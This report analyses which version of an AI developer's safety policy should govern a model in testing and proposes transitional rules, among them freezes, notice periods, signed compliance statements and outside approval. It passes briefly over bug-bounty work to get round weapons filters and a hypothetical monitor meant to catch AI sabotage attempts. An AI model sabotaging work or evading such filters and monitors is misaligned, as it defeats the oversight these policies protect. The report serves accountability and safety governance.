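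In practice, developers apply the policy version in force at release. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4 under a version that was eight days old and Mythos 5 under one two weeks old, and OpenAI judged o3 under one a day old. Neither company explained why the newest version applied, and no one at either company appears to have publicly defended applying it as a general rule.

Critics have mostly implied, rather than stated, which version should govern. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its plan or updating the plan first, which suggests that an update the day before would have met his objection. Ryan Greenblatt objected when Anthropic made that kind of late update. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to disclose any model that crosses an old threshold but not its replacement. Anthropic would then have to check models against both versions, as in the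 stricter-of-two test, but would only have to publish any difference in the results.

Anthropic already holds itself to fixed wording for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives each former goal with its original wording and date. On February 19, 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to do this. It completed the goal on October 6, nearly three months early, and anyone can compare that claim with the February text. The goal still left some room for interpretation because it referred to the participants' "current" abilities, which Anthropic measured in bounties it ran between April and September.

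### The case for the latest version

The argument for the release version has three premises.

1. *The newest text contains the developer's best understanding of the risks.* When it published version 3.0, Anthropic said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it. But developers also amend their policies for reasons other than new knowledge. Anthropic attributes the main change in version 3.0 to the problem of less careful competitors, and adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". That may be a good reason for a new strategy, but it is not a discovery that the old safeguards were unnecessary.

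2. *A known mistake should not bind anyone.* In its 2023 policy, Anthropic specified that staff should use 1 percent of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities in testing. It dropped the figure thirteen months later because such specific methods can become outdated. Holding a model to that figure merely because its training had begun earlier would have helped nobody. But developers may call a rule mistaken either because it does no good or because it costs more than they expected. They can drop a useless rule without loss, but a costly one may still protect people, and the person who decides which kind it is usually also wants to launch the model.

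3. *One text for every model is simpler than several.* This is a real advantage at a company like Anthropic, which put four versions into effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026. But changing the text in the middle of testing also complicates matters, because staff plan the tests under one version and judge the results under another. Anthropic's reason for letting Risk Reports leave out very recent changes also supports keeping the policy still while staff assess a model.

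Even if all three premises are true, they mainly support adopting the new text for the developer's next model. To justify applying it to the model now in testing, the developer also has to show that keeping the old text for one more model would do real harm or waste a lot of effort.

### The case for a fixed version

The opposing argument needs four premises.

1. *A safety framework matters most when it is inconvenient*, since a developer would take the convenient precautions anyway. One could reply that a framework also organises work and informs the public. Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as public goals and not hard commitments, and late changes do less damage to goals of that kind. But the ASL-3 standard was a condition of release.

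2. *When a requirement becomes inconvenient, the developer will often prefer to change it.* This is a tendency and has exceptions. OpenAI held back training runs for Astra, and Anthropic delayed pretraining to meet higher standards.

3. *If the developer can apply the change to the model at hand, people will expect it to, and will stop preparing for the old requirement or trusting it.* The main objection is that amending a policy takes effort, as it did with version 3.0. But Anthropic changed the insider footnote within seven weeks of the previous version, so a small amendment can be much quicker.

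4. *Outsiders have relied on the text.* GovAI says that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic can answer that it has always intended its policy to be "a living document", so nobody should be surprised when it changes. This is a good answer to anyone who expected the policy to stay the same for years. It is a weaker answer to someone who assumed that Anthropic would at least finish testing a model under the rules with which it began.

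The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the reasoning behind the third premise in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a government that always does what seems best at the time can get worse results than one bound by a rule, even if it is well informed and wants only the public good. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want houses built on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy, and people build because they can foresee this. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan made in advance is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out.

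The same can happen inside an AI company. Suppose the company has promised to put a certain safeguard in place before releasing a model, and its leaders value the possible outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented and account for harm to the public.

| Outcome on release day | Value to the leaders |
|---|---|
| The safeguard is ready and the model comes out on time | 10 |
| The safeguard is missing, and the leaders amend the promise and release the model | 6 |
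| The safeguard is missing, and the leaders delay the release | 4 |

Months earlier, the product teams must decide whether to build the safeguard. They lose 3 if they build it, because it takes time from other work, and 5 if the release is delayed.

If the leaders are free to amend the promise for this model, they will do so whenever the safeguard is missing, because 6 is better than 4. The teams know this, so they expect no delay and do not build the safeguard, and the leaders get 6. If the leaders cannot amend the promise, the teams will spend 3 on the safeguard to avoid losing 5, and the leaders will get 10, which is 4 more than they get when they are free to amend it.

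But the promise may have been a bad one. Let *p* be the probability that the teams cannot finish the safeguard by release day however early they start. Building it then prevents a delay with probability 1 − *p*, and is worth the effort only if

5(1 − *p*) > 3, which means *p* < 0.4

If *p* is below 40 percent, the teams build the safeguard, and a fixed promise gives the leaders an average of 10(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, which is more than 7.6. If *p* is above 40 percent, the teams give up, every release is late, and the leaders get 4 instead of the 6 they could have had by amending.

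A fixed version of the policy works best for requirements that staff can probably meet if they start early. OpenAI's promise to measure persuasion was one of these, and stronger controls on employees who handle the model weights may be another. Protection against the most capable states probably isn't one, at least for a company acting alone. The argument for fixed versions is much stronger for the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic changed in spring 2025 than for the distant thresholds that Anthropic gave up in version 3.0 of its policy.

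### How aircraft certification fixes the standard

Aircraft manufacturers face the same question, because an airliner takes years to design and safety standards change in the meantime. In the United States, a company seeking a type certificate, the government's approval of a design, must generally meet the standards in effect on the day it applied (14 CFR 21.17).

That date holds only while the application is in effect, which is five years for transport-category aircraft, including airliners, and three years for other aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve a longer period if the applicant shows when it applies that it needs one. If the time runs out, the company can file a new application or extend the old one and accept more recent standards. Suppose a company applied for an airliner certificate on January 1, 2020, extended the application, and receives the certificate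 on July 1, 2026. It may choose the date of the standards it will meet, but that date cannot be more than five years before the certificate, so the earliest is July 1, 2021.

There are several exceptions. The FAA can specify other requirements, and it sets special conditions for a design with novel features the existing standards do not adequately cover. Noise and emissions rules have their own dates. A manufacturer can choose to meet an amendment made after it applied, but it must then also meet any other amendment the FAA finds directly related. If the FAA later finds an approved aircraft unsafe, it can order owners to correct the problem, whatever standards applied to the original design.

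Much of this would suit AI. A time limit would keep a fixed version from tying a developer to obsolete rules, though for AI models the limit should probably be closer to one year than five. Requiring developers to accept related amendments would stop them from adopting only the convenient parts of a revision.

The FAA can let an aircraft manufacturer choose a later amendment because the manufacturer does not write the standards. An AI developer writes its own safety policy and could draft a looser version just before choosing it, so it needs a stricter rule on loosening. The manufacturer's application also has an official date, but an AI developer files nothing when it starts pretraining. It would have to record the date somewhere an outside reviewer could check.

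### Tightening at once, loosening later

A developer could apply stricter requirements to all its models immediately, so that every model is covered when a new danger is discovered, and apply looser requirements only to models whose pretraining has not yet begun. The developer could still correct an excessive requirement, though not for a model already awaiting release. Under this rule, Anthropic would have gained nothing for Opus 4 by narrowing the insider footnote eight days before the launch, and few people would have had reason to suspect the timing.

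Amendments that loosen a policy should be treated differently from those that tighten it because the harm from a mistake falls on different people. A developer that keeps an unnecessary rule for one more model loses mostly its own time and money, whereas if it drops a necessary rule, the public bears much of the risk. But people also lose out when a safe and useful model is released late, and a less careful competitor may gain customers in the meantime.

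The rule would also be less of a burden than it might seem wherever crossing a threshold leads mainly to reports and reviews. METR thought Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026 might plausibly have crossed the AI research threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from them were low. For any of those models whose training began before July 8, the rule would have applied the April wording as well as the later one, and the April threshold is easier to cross. Anthropic might then have had to declare the threshold met several months sooner and submit to a compulsory outside review, which is a modest burden for keeping to the wording under which it trained the models.

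Someone has to decide whether a change loosens the policy, and people disagree about this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report, Mowshowitz again objected that the new wording of CB-2 was too narrow. He found the new AI research wording "harder to parse but fine", although the July revision could only make that threshold harder to meet. The stricter-of-two test largely avoids this problem because staff assess the model under each text and apply the more demanding result, so they don't have to agree on whether the change loosens the policy.

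### Five hard cases

Neither version 2.2 nor version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is stricter overall, but a developer can still follow the stricter version of each requirement. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to meet version 2.2's release conditions for any model in training on February 24, 2026, and also cover the model in a Risk Report. Staff would have had to do some of the same analysis twice, but only for models already in training. The rule would have mattered most if such a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because version 2.2's promise to pause would still have applied to it.

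Before July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely inside the company. The change loosens internal oversight but tightens security. If Anthropic is right about the danger of leaks, applying the old rule to reports on older models would make those models less safe.

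The asymmetric rule therefore needs an exception for requirements that do harm, and somebody with no stake in the release should have to approve its use. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this. The exception should cover only harm that the safeguard itself causes, not harm from falling behind competitors, because a company could use Anthropic's argument about competitors against any expensive safeguard.

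Developers often make a new model by giving an old one more training, so the rule has to specify when the new model began. If the rule counts from the extra training, a company could loosen a requirement, fine-tune an old model and release it under the looser text, all within days. If it counts from the original pretraining, an obsolete requirement could apply for years to models built from the original. Counting from the original pretraining but letting the old text expire after a fixed period, as in aviation, avoids both problems.

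Aviation also shows why stricter amendments should apply immediately to models built from earlier ones. When a manufacturer changes an approved design, the change must generally meet current standards, but older standards can continue to apply to unaffected parts. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967.

Suppose that when training begins, a framework requires monitoring that catches 80 percent of sabotage attempts. The developer raises the figure to 95 percent during training and lowers it to 85 percent before release. The stricter-of-two test requires 85 percent, the higher of the figures in force at the start of training and at release. The asymmetric rule requires 95 percent, because the increase applied at once and the later reduction applies only to new models. In general, the asymmetric rule requires the highest figure in force at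 any time from the start of training to release.

A model that Anthropic began training in mid-April 2026 and released in mid-June would have started under version 3.1 and passed through version 3.2 to version 3.3. The asymmetric rule gives outsiders more certainty, since a developer cannot announce a tightening and withdraw it before anyone benefits. But a developer that cannot undo a hasty tightening may hesitate to make one, especially after an accident, when it must act before knowing exactly what will work. The stricter-of-two test seems better for this reason, although it leaves the developer free to reverse its own improvements.

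The thresholds and safeguards should stay as the governing version sets them, but staff should be able to replace a test that no longer works. OpenAI, for example, has retired a faulty biology test and would gain nothing by running it on older models. A developer could misuse this rule by choosing an easier test. But a developer with no working test has lost some of its evidence that the model is safe, and under version 2.2 that loss alone could have made the stronger safeguards compulsory.

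Anthropic planned for one such failure in that version. Staff could rule out both AI research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, Anthropic could no longer rule out the thresholds this way and had to start testing for them directly.

### Four models under the four answers

| Model and requirement | Training-start version | Decision version | Release version | Stricter-of-two test |
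|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: protection against insiders | Earlier than 2.2, exact version unknown; compliance with the old footnote unknown | Unknown: 2.1 if before May 14, otherwise 2.2 | 2.2; Anthropic judged that it complied | Old footnote also applies; compliance unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5: CB-2 | Almost certainly earlier than 3.3, exact version unknown; probably crossed under 3.1 | Probably 3.3; not crossed | 3.3; not crossed | Probably crossed, if training began under the wording in 3.1 |
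| o3: High capability | 2023 text; weapons rating uncertain, persuasion unknown | Unknown: 2023 text or version 2 | Version 2; not High | 2023 ratings also needed; result unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra: Critical cyber capability | Almost certainly version 2; treated as Critical | Version 2; treated as Critical | Version 2, as far as is known; treated as Critical | The same |

For Opus 4, Mythos 5 and o3, only the release version gives a clear answer from public documents, and each time that answer favours the developer. Applying the other versions requires dates or test results that the companies have not published. This partly supports using the release version, since a rule that outsiders cannot check is of little use. But the companies could easily supply most of the missing information, because they know when they began training each model and could assess it under both versions of the policy.

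The stricter-of-two test would have affected the three models differently. Anthropic would have had to either show that its security around Opus 4 met the old footnote's requirements, use interim measures or postpone the release. OpenAI would have had to rate o3 for persuasion and test it as the 2023 text required, which might have taken some weeks. Anthropic could have released Mythos 5 on the same day, since crossing CB-2 does not block a release, but it would have had to say that the model had crossed the threshold.

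The choice of version makes no difference for Astra, because OpenAI's framework left the Critical safeguards blank throughout. When the company specified them in August and September 2026, the new requirements counted as a tightening, so they would have applied at once under the asymmetric rule. A rule about which version governs can only hold a developer to standards it has already written.

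## Transitional rules that could prevent convenient timing

A developer gains little from a late amendment to its safety policy if the old version still applies to models already in testing. Rules about when and how a developer may amend its policy could also make late amendments less useful, or at least easier to judge.

Several authors have proposed rules for AI safety frameworks, mainly about disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that changelogs with reasons could help outsiders, who otherwise struggle to tell whether a company has adapted or weakened a commitment. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, proposes an "enumeration duty", under which a developer would list all material changes to a commitment and the direction of each. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to report any model that crosses an old threshold but not its replacement. None of these proposals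 would delay an amendment. The notice periods, freezes, signed statements, outside approvals and expiring exceptions below are this report's own adaptations of rules from other fields to the cases of 2025 and 2026.

### Publication before effect

Under the simplest rule, an amendment takes effect only once the developer publishes it. California's 30-day deadline allows a company to release a model under a text that nobody outside the company has seen, and this rule would prevent that. But the rule was already Anthropic's policy in May 2025, and it did not prevent the change to the insider footnote, because the company could publish the new footnote and apply it on the same day. OpenAI would also have satisfied the rule, since it published its rewritten framework one day before it released o3.

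The rule places almost no burden on developers, but a developer can evade it by editing a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu collected the public frameworks of twelve developers and found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two of the nine contained material changes. Developers would therefore also have to number every version and keep the old ones online.

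Readers also have to be able to find the changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and compared the changes with any explanations the developers gave. For 64 percent of the material changes, the explanation did not make clear that the commitment had changed and in which direction. This happened more often with weakened commitments (70 percent) than with strengthened ones (52 percent).

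A redline, a copy with every edit marked, solves much of this problem. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 showed all five material changes that Zhu found, while its written summaries left two of the five unclear. Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes.

These percentages are approximate. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks, and they often disagreed with the final codes on whether an explanation had announced a change fully or only in part. But a list of changes would have helped readers of version 3.0.

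### Thirty days' notice

A minimum notice period requires a delay between when an amendment is published and when it takes effect. The table starts each period on the day the amendment took effect. It omits version 3.2, which strengthened outside oversight.

| Amendment | Notice starts | 30 days end | 90 days end | Releases that 30 days would have kept under the old text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic RSP 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | April 30 | June 29 | None |
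| OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2 | April 15, 2025 | May 15 | July 14 | o3 and o4-mini |
| Anthropic RSP 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | June 13 | August 12 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic RSP 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | March 26 | May 25 | None |
| Anthropic RSP 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | May 2 | July 1 | The model of April 16 |
| Anthropic RSP 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | June 25 | August 24 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 |
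| Anthropic RSP 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | August 7 | October 6 | Claude Opus 5 |

The new insider footnote would have taken effect 22 days after the release of Opus 4, and the new CB-2 wording 16 days after the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic would have had to meet the old requirements on both release days or postpone the launches.

But a company that knew about the notice period would publish its amendments earlier. Anthropic could have announced the footnote on April 22, 2025, and the CB-2 wording on May 10, 2026, and released both models on schedule under the new text. By April 22 it was already preparing for ASL-3, so it would still have known which model the footnote would help. The main benefit of the notice period would have been time for scrutiny. Greenblatt published his objections nine days after the footnote changed. With 30 days' notice, he could have raised them three weeks before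 the change took effect.

US securities law uses a longer waiting period to address a similar problem. Directors and officers of a listed company often know things that investors do not, and they are barred from trading on that knowledge. Rule 10b5-1 gives them a defence if they set up a trading plan before they learned the information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed tightening the defence in *Rule 10b5-1 and Insider Trading* (2022), citing concern that people were abusing it to trade opportunistically.

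The current rule, set out in the eCFR's *Trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, requires a director or officer to wait at least 90 days after adopting a trading plan before making the first trade. The wait extends to two business days after the company discloses its results for the quarter in which the plan was adopted, if that is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Most other people must wait 30 days. If someone changes the amount, price or timing of the planned trades, the altered plan counts as a new one and the wait begins again.

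An AI developer could likewise treat a change to a threshold or a required safeguard as a new commitment that it may rely on only after a waiting period. The precedent is imperfect, because Rule 10b5-1 imposes no waiting period on a company that trades in its own shares, and a developer amending its own policy resembles the company more than a director. The link to quarterly results is still useful, because the wait for directors is meant to outlast their private knowledge. The equivalent for a developer would be to wait until it has published the test results of the models it was working on when it made the change.

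A developer could evade a notice period by publishing a looser draft early and holding it until it was needed for a model release. SEC Rule 10b5-1 largely prevents the equivalent in stock trading by barring people from holding several overlapping trading plans. Under SEC staff guidance, cancelling even one planned trade ends the plan, and the time before a new plan begins counts in judging that new plan. Similarly, an announced amendment to an AI framework could either take effect on the announced date or lapse, and any change to its wording could restart the notice period.

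### Why a delay can weaken self-interest

Delaying when an amendment takes effect can also change what its drafters want from it. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) discusses rules that make decision-makers uncertain who will gain from a decision, so that they can't easily favour themselves. One example is the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, under which a change to Congress members' pay takes effect only after the next election of representatives. A member who may lose her seat doesn't know whether she or her replacement will get a pay rise. Without the delay, she would have a strong reason to vote for one.

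A delay before a rule takes effect relies on people being less able to predict their distant interests than their immediate ones, without hiding any information from the decision-maker. Vermeule doubts that making a rule last longer would work as well, since a decision-maker who cares mostly about the near future will take the immediate benefit, which a delay would remove, and ignore the harm the rule might do her later.

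The argument applies only partly to an AI developer. A member of Congress may be out of office when the pay rise arrives, but a developer will still be bound by its own policy when an amendment takes effect. However long the delay, the developer will usually gain from looser requirements, whichever model they apply to first. A delay can only make it harder to predict the gain for a particular model. For example, how much a narrower insider footnote will help in three months depends on the company's model capabilities and security at that point. A developer that has to wait therefore can't fit the wording so closely to test results it has just seen.

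A waiting period for amendments works only if it is longer than the developer can see ahead. Thirty days would have been too short for Opus 4. With a 90-day period, Anthropic would have had to publish the new footnote by February 21, 2025, a few days before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 for its next most advanced model only after that release.

A 90-day waiting period would have caused problems in 2026, however. By the end of April, Anthropic would have announced versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, but none would have been in force. Version 3.0 would have taken effect on May 25 and version 3.1, which cleared up some of its ambiguities, on July 1. For the 37 days in between, Anthropic would have had to apply a text it had already corrected.

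Vermeule identifies two more general costs. People who have to decide before they know who will gain may also lack information that would improve the decision, and if they have nothing to gain, they may not act at all. Both costs matter here because testing often reveals that a rule is badly written, and a company that gets no benefit from fixing it may leave it alone. Anthropic does not seem inactive, with five new versions of its policy in 2026. OpenAI might be, since Zhu counts only two versions of its framework and the company left its Critical safeguards blank for 16 months.

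### Freezing the calendar or the model

A freeze would prevent a developer from loosening its requirements for a model between the start of the model's evaluation and its release. It could bar the developer from adopting any looser requirements during that time, or it could let the developer adopt them but not apply them to that model.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends against amending the fundamental elements of electoral law less than a year before a vote. Its *Revised Interpretative Declaration on the Stability of Electoral Law* (2024) includes among these elements the right to vote, constituency boundaries, the conversion of votes into seats, and the membership of electoral commissions. The aim is legal certainty, so that late changes do not undermine confidence in the election. For an AI framework, the equivalent elements would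 be the thresholds, the required safeguards, and who decides whether a model meets them.

A one-year freeze before an election every four years leaves three years for reform, but Anthropic releases models too often for a similar freeze to work. It released models on May 28 and June 9, 2026, so a 30-day freeze before each release would have been continuous from April 28 to June 8. An earlier freeze would have covered March 17 to April 15. On a rough count of all its releases between February 5 and September 28, about 170 of the 236 days, or 72 percent, fell within the 30 days before a release. One release more or fewer could move that figure by up to 13 percentage points. Of the five versions of its safety policy in 2026, all but version 3.0 took effect within 30 days before a release.

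Under a freeze on loosenings, roughly half of all material changes could still take effect immediately. Zhu found that 75 percent of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere, but the share falls to about 48 percent if the 173 newly added commitments also count as changes. However, a developer that found a mistake in its policy would have to wait for one of the few gaps between launches to loosen the policy, and it might rush the amendment to finish it in time.

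A freeze attached to the model lets a developer amend its policy at any time but keeps each model already in testing under the old text. Suppose a developer releases a model every 30 days and tests each one for the 30 days before release. A calendar freeze covering the testing periods would never end. With a freeze attached to the model, the developer could adopt a looser text on any day, and only the model then in testing would stay under the old one. If testing took 60 days, two models would. The Venice Commission's code of good practice mentions a similar solution for elections, in which lawmakers may amend the law but the old system still applies to the next vote, at least if it takes place within a year.

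A freeze attached to the model would probably have kept Opus 4, o3 and Mythos 5 under the earlier versions of their developers' policies, since the developers had very likely begun testing them before the amendments. The effect on version 3.0 is uncertain because Anthropic has not said whether it was already evaluating Mythos Preview in late February.

The obvious way to evade the freeze is to delay the official start of the evaluation. Staff could test a model informally, see the results, loosen the rule and then begin the official tests. The freeze should therefore start with the first test for a dangerous capability, whatever the company calls it. An outside reviewer could find that date in computer logs. Leaders may still be able to guess a model's abilities before any test, based on its size and on earlier models. A freeze from the start of pretraining, as under the stricter-of-two test,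 gives better protection but keeps mistakes in the policy in force for longer.

### Results under both texts

A developer that is allowed to apply an amended policy immediately could still report what the old policy would have required. It would not have to follow the old requirements, even if they were stricter. This would extend Mowshowitz's request from thresholds to required safeguards.

The rule would have affected Mythos 5 most clearly, because Anthropic would have had to publish a verdict under the old CB-2 wording. For Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to say whether its security dealt with "most insider risk". The rule usually adds little work, because staff can judge the same evidence against both the old and new wording, but it adds more when the old text required a different test, as with o3 and persuasion.

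A company could evade the duty by reading the old text generously, much as OpenAI's critics say it did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but this would at least leave a written interpretation that others could challenge. It could also change a rule in small steps. Three increases of 10 percent raise a threshold by 33 percent (1.1³ = 1.331), but a report that compares each version only with the previous one would never show an increase of more than 10 percent. Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, so a July comparison with only the previous version would have left out the February wording. Comparing each model with the oldest wording in force during the past year would deal with this, though this would mean more work for companies that amend often.

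### A signed statement of compliance

Reports on both texts cover little of what happened before the amendment, which was Greenblatt's main concern in May 2025. On the day an amendment takes effect, a senior officer could sign a public statement on whether the company had complied with the old text until then. The officer would also name any model for which the old requirement had already become binding.

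Rule 10b5-1 also requires a director or officer to certify, on the day she adopts a trading plan, that she is not aware of any material nonpublic information about the company or its shares and is acting in good faith. A direct copy of this requirement for safety policy amendments would have AI executives certify that they knew of no unpublished test results that the amendment might affect. Hardly anyone could honestly sign this at a company that nearly always has a model in testing. A statement about whether the company is complying with its safety policy is more practical, because the company needs to know that anyway.

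On May 14, 2025, Anthropic could have said that ASL-3 security was not yet required for Opus 4, which would have shown that it had not yet made the capability decision. It could have said that it met the old footnote's requirements, either fully or through interim measures. Or it could have admitted a breach. With any of these answers, the public would know more than it does now.

Anthropic did something similar in October 2024, when it published version 2.0 of its policy and disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the previous version. That suggests companies can tolerate such disclosures, although these shortfalls were minor. Admitting a serious breach would be much more embarrassing, and a company might keep a bad rule to avoid signing a statement about it. It could also amend the rule before any model made it binding, which is what requiring a statement should encourage.

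A signed statement is weaker if the officer who signs it also interprets the policy, as at Anthropic. The statement should therefore give the date of the capability decision and any interpretation on which compliance depends. Employees could help check it. Anthropic's revised policy on reporting noncompliance, published in March 2026, lets staff make informal inquiries about possible violations. A false statement might also violate California's ban on misleading claims about compliance.

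### Outside approval for late loosenings

Vermeule distinguishes between rules that make it uncertain who will gain from a decision and conflict-of-interest rules, which bar people from deciding matters that benefit them. A requirement for outside approval is the second kind. The approver can know every test result and which model the amendment will help, so the decision avoids the lack of information that a long delay can cause.

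At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is the obvious candidate to review amendments, though it would need the power to refuse them. That power might not have changed the insider footnote, because the Trust may have had no objection. The Trust would have had more influence if it also had to publish its reasons, because it would then have had to explain why a standard acceptable since October 2024 was too strict a week before the launch.

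A developer could weaken the safeguard by choosing a friendly approver, withholding information or asking for an answer the night before a release. If the old text stays in force until the approver accepts the change, a company gains nothing by asking late. Finding an independent approver is harder. GovAI report Anthropic's view that broader outside review is not currently feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. They reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. Until then, a few reviewers would have to handle requests from every large developer, and they might approve too readily or cause long delays.

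The Venice Commission also says its one-year principle should not block late reforms that meet international electoral standards if the government and the opposition agree on them and the public has been widely consulted. An unfair change is less likely if the people it would hurt have accepted it. AI companies have no opposition party, and an independent approver is only a partial substitute.

### An emergency exception that expires

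Any rule that keeps the old version of a policy in force will sometimes preserve a harmful requirement. Anthropic's old rule on sharing unredacted Risk Reports with staff may have been one. It would be foolish to wait a month to change such a requirement.

An exception for these cases needs narrow wording and a fixed end. GovAI describe how Anthropic widened its exception. The original policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version broadened this into the clause on competitors that lack equivalent safeguards. A company could escape the other transitional rules by widening the exception, unless those rules also apply to the exception.

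In a workable version, the developer would name the model and the requirement, publish the reason, and suspend the requirement for 30 days. When the suspension ended, the developer would have to meet the old requirement, obtain outside approval for a lasting change, or withdraw the model. If Anthropic had suspended the old insider footnote on the day it released Opus 4, the suspension would have ended on June 21, 2025. But Anthropic would have needed to show that the footnote itself was causing harm, and a missed launch date would not have counted as harm.

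If an emergency lasts 30 days, a developer might declare a new one the day after the previous one expired. The old requirement would then apply on one day in 31, or about 3 percent of the time. Limiting emergencies to 30 days in any 180 would keep it in force at least 83 percent of the time. The Venice Commission is stricter about who can create an exception. Once an election is called, it advises against any amendment to electoral law that is not strictly necessary to comply with a binding decision of a constitutional, supreme or international court. Under this rule, politicians who would benefit from a change can't declare the emergency themselves.

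Letting an exception expire also cannot undo every kind of harm. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. If thieves copy a model's weights during a 30-day suspension of a security rule, restoring the rule does not recover the weights. An exception to a security rule should therefore require interim protection from the first day, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did when ASL-3 safeguards were not ready.

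### Choosing among the rules

Some of these rules make others less necessary. If a freeze keeps every model in testing under the old policy, a 30-day notice period adds little protection for those models. The notice period still gives outsiders time to criticise the policy that will apply to later models, but a developer that wanted fewer rules could drop this one first. Outside approval is useful mainly for making exceptions to the freeze when a requirement turns out to be impossible or harmful.

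The freeze is also the rule developers have most reason to resist, since it can delay a launch. A developer unwilling to accept that could start with results under both texts, a signed statement, and a redline that lists each material change. Together these would usually take some days of staff work. Under these requirements, Anthropic could still have released Opus 4 on May 22 under the new footnote, but it would have had to say on May 14 whether it had been complying with the old one.
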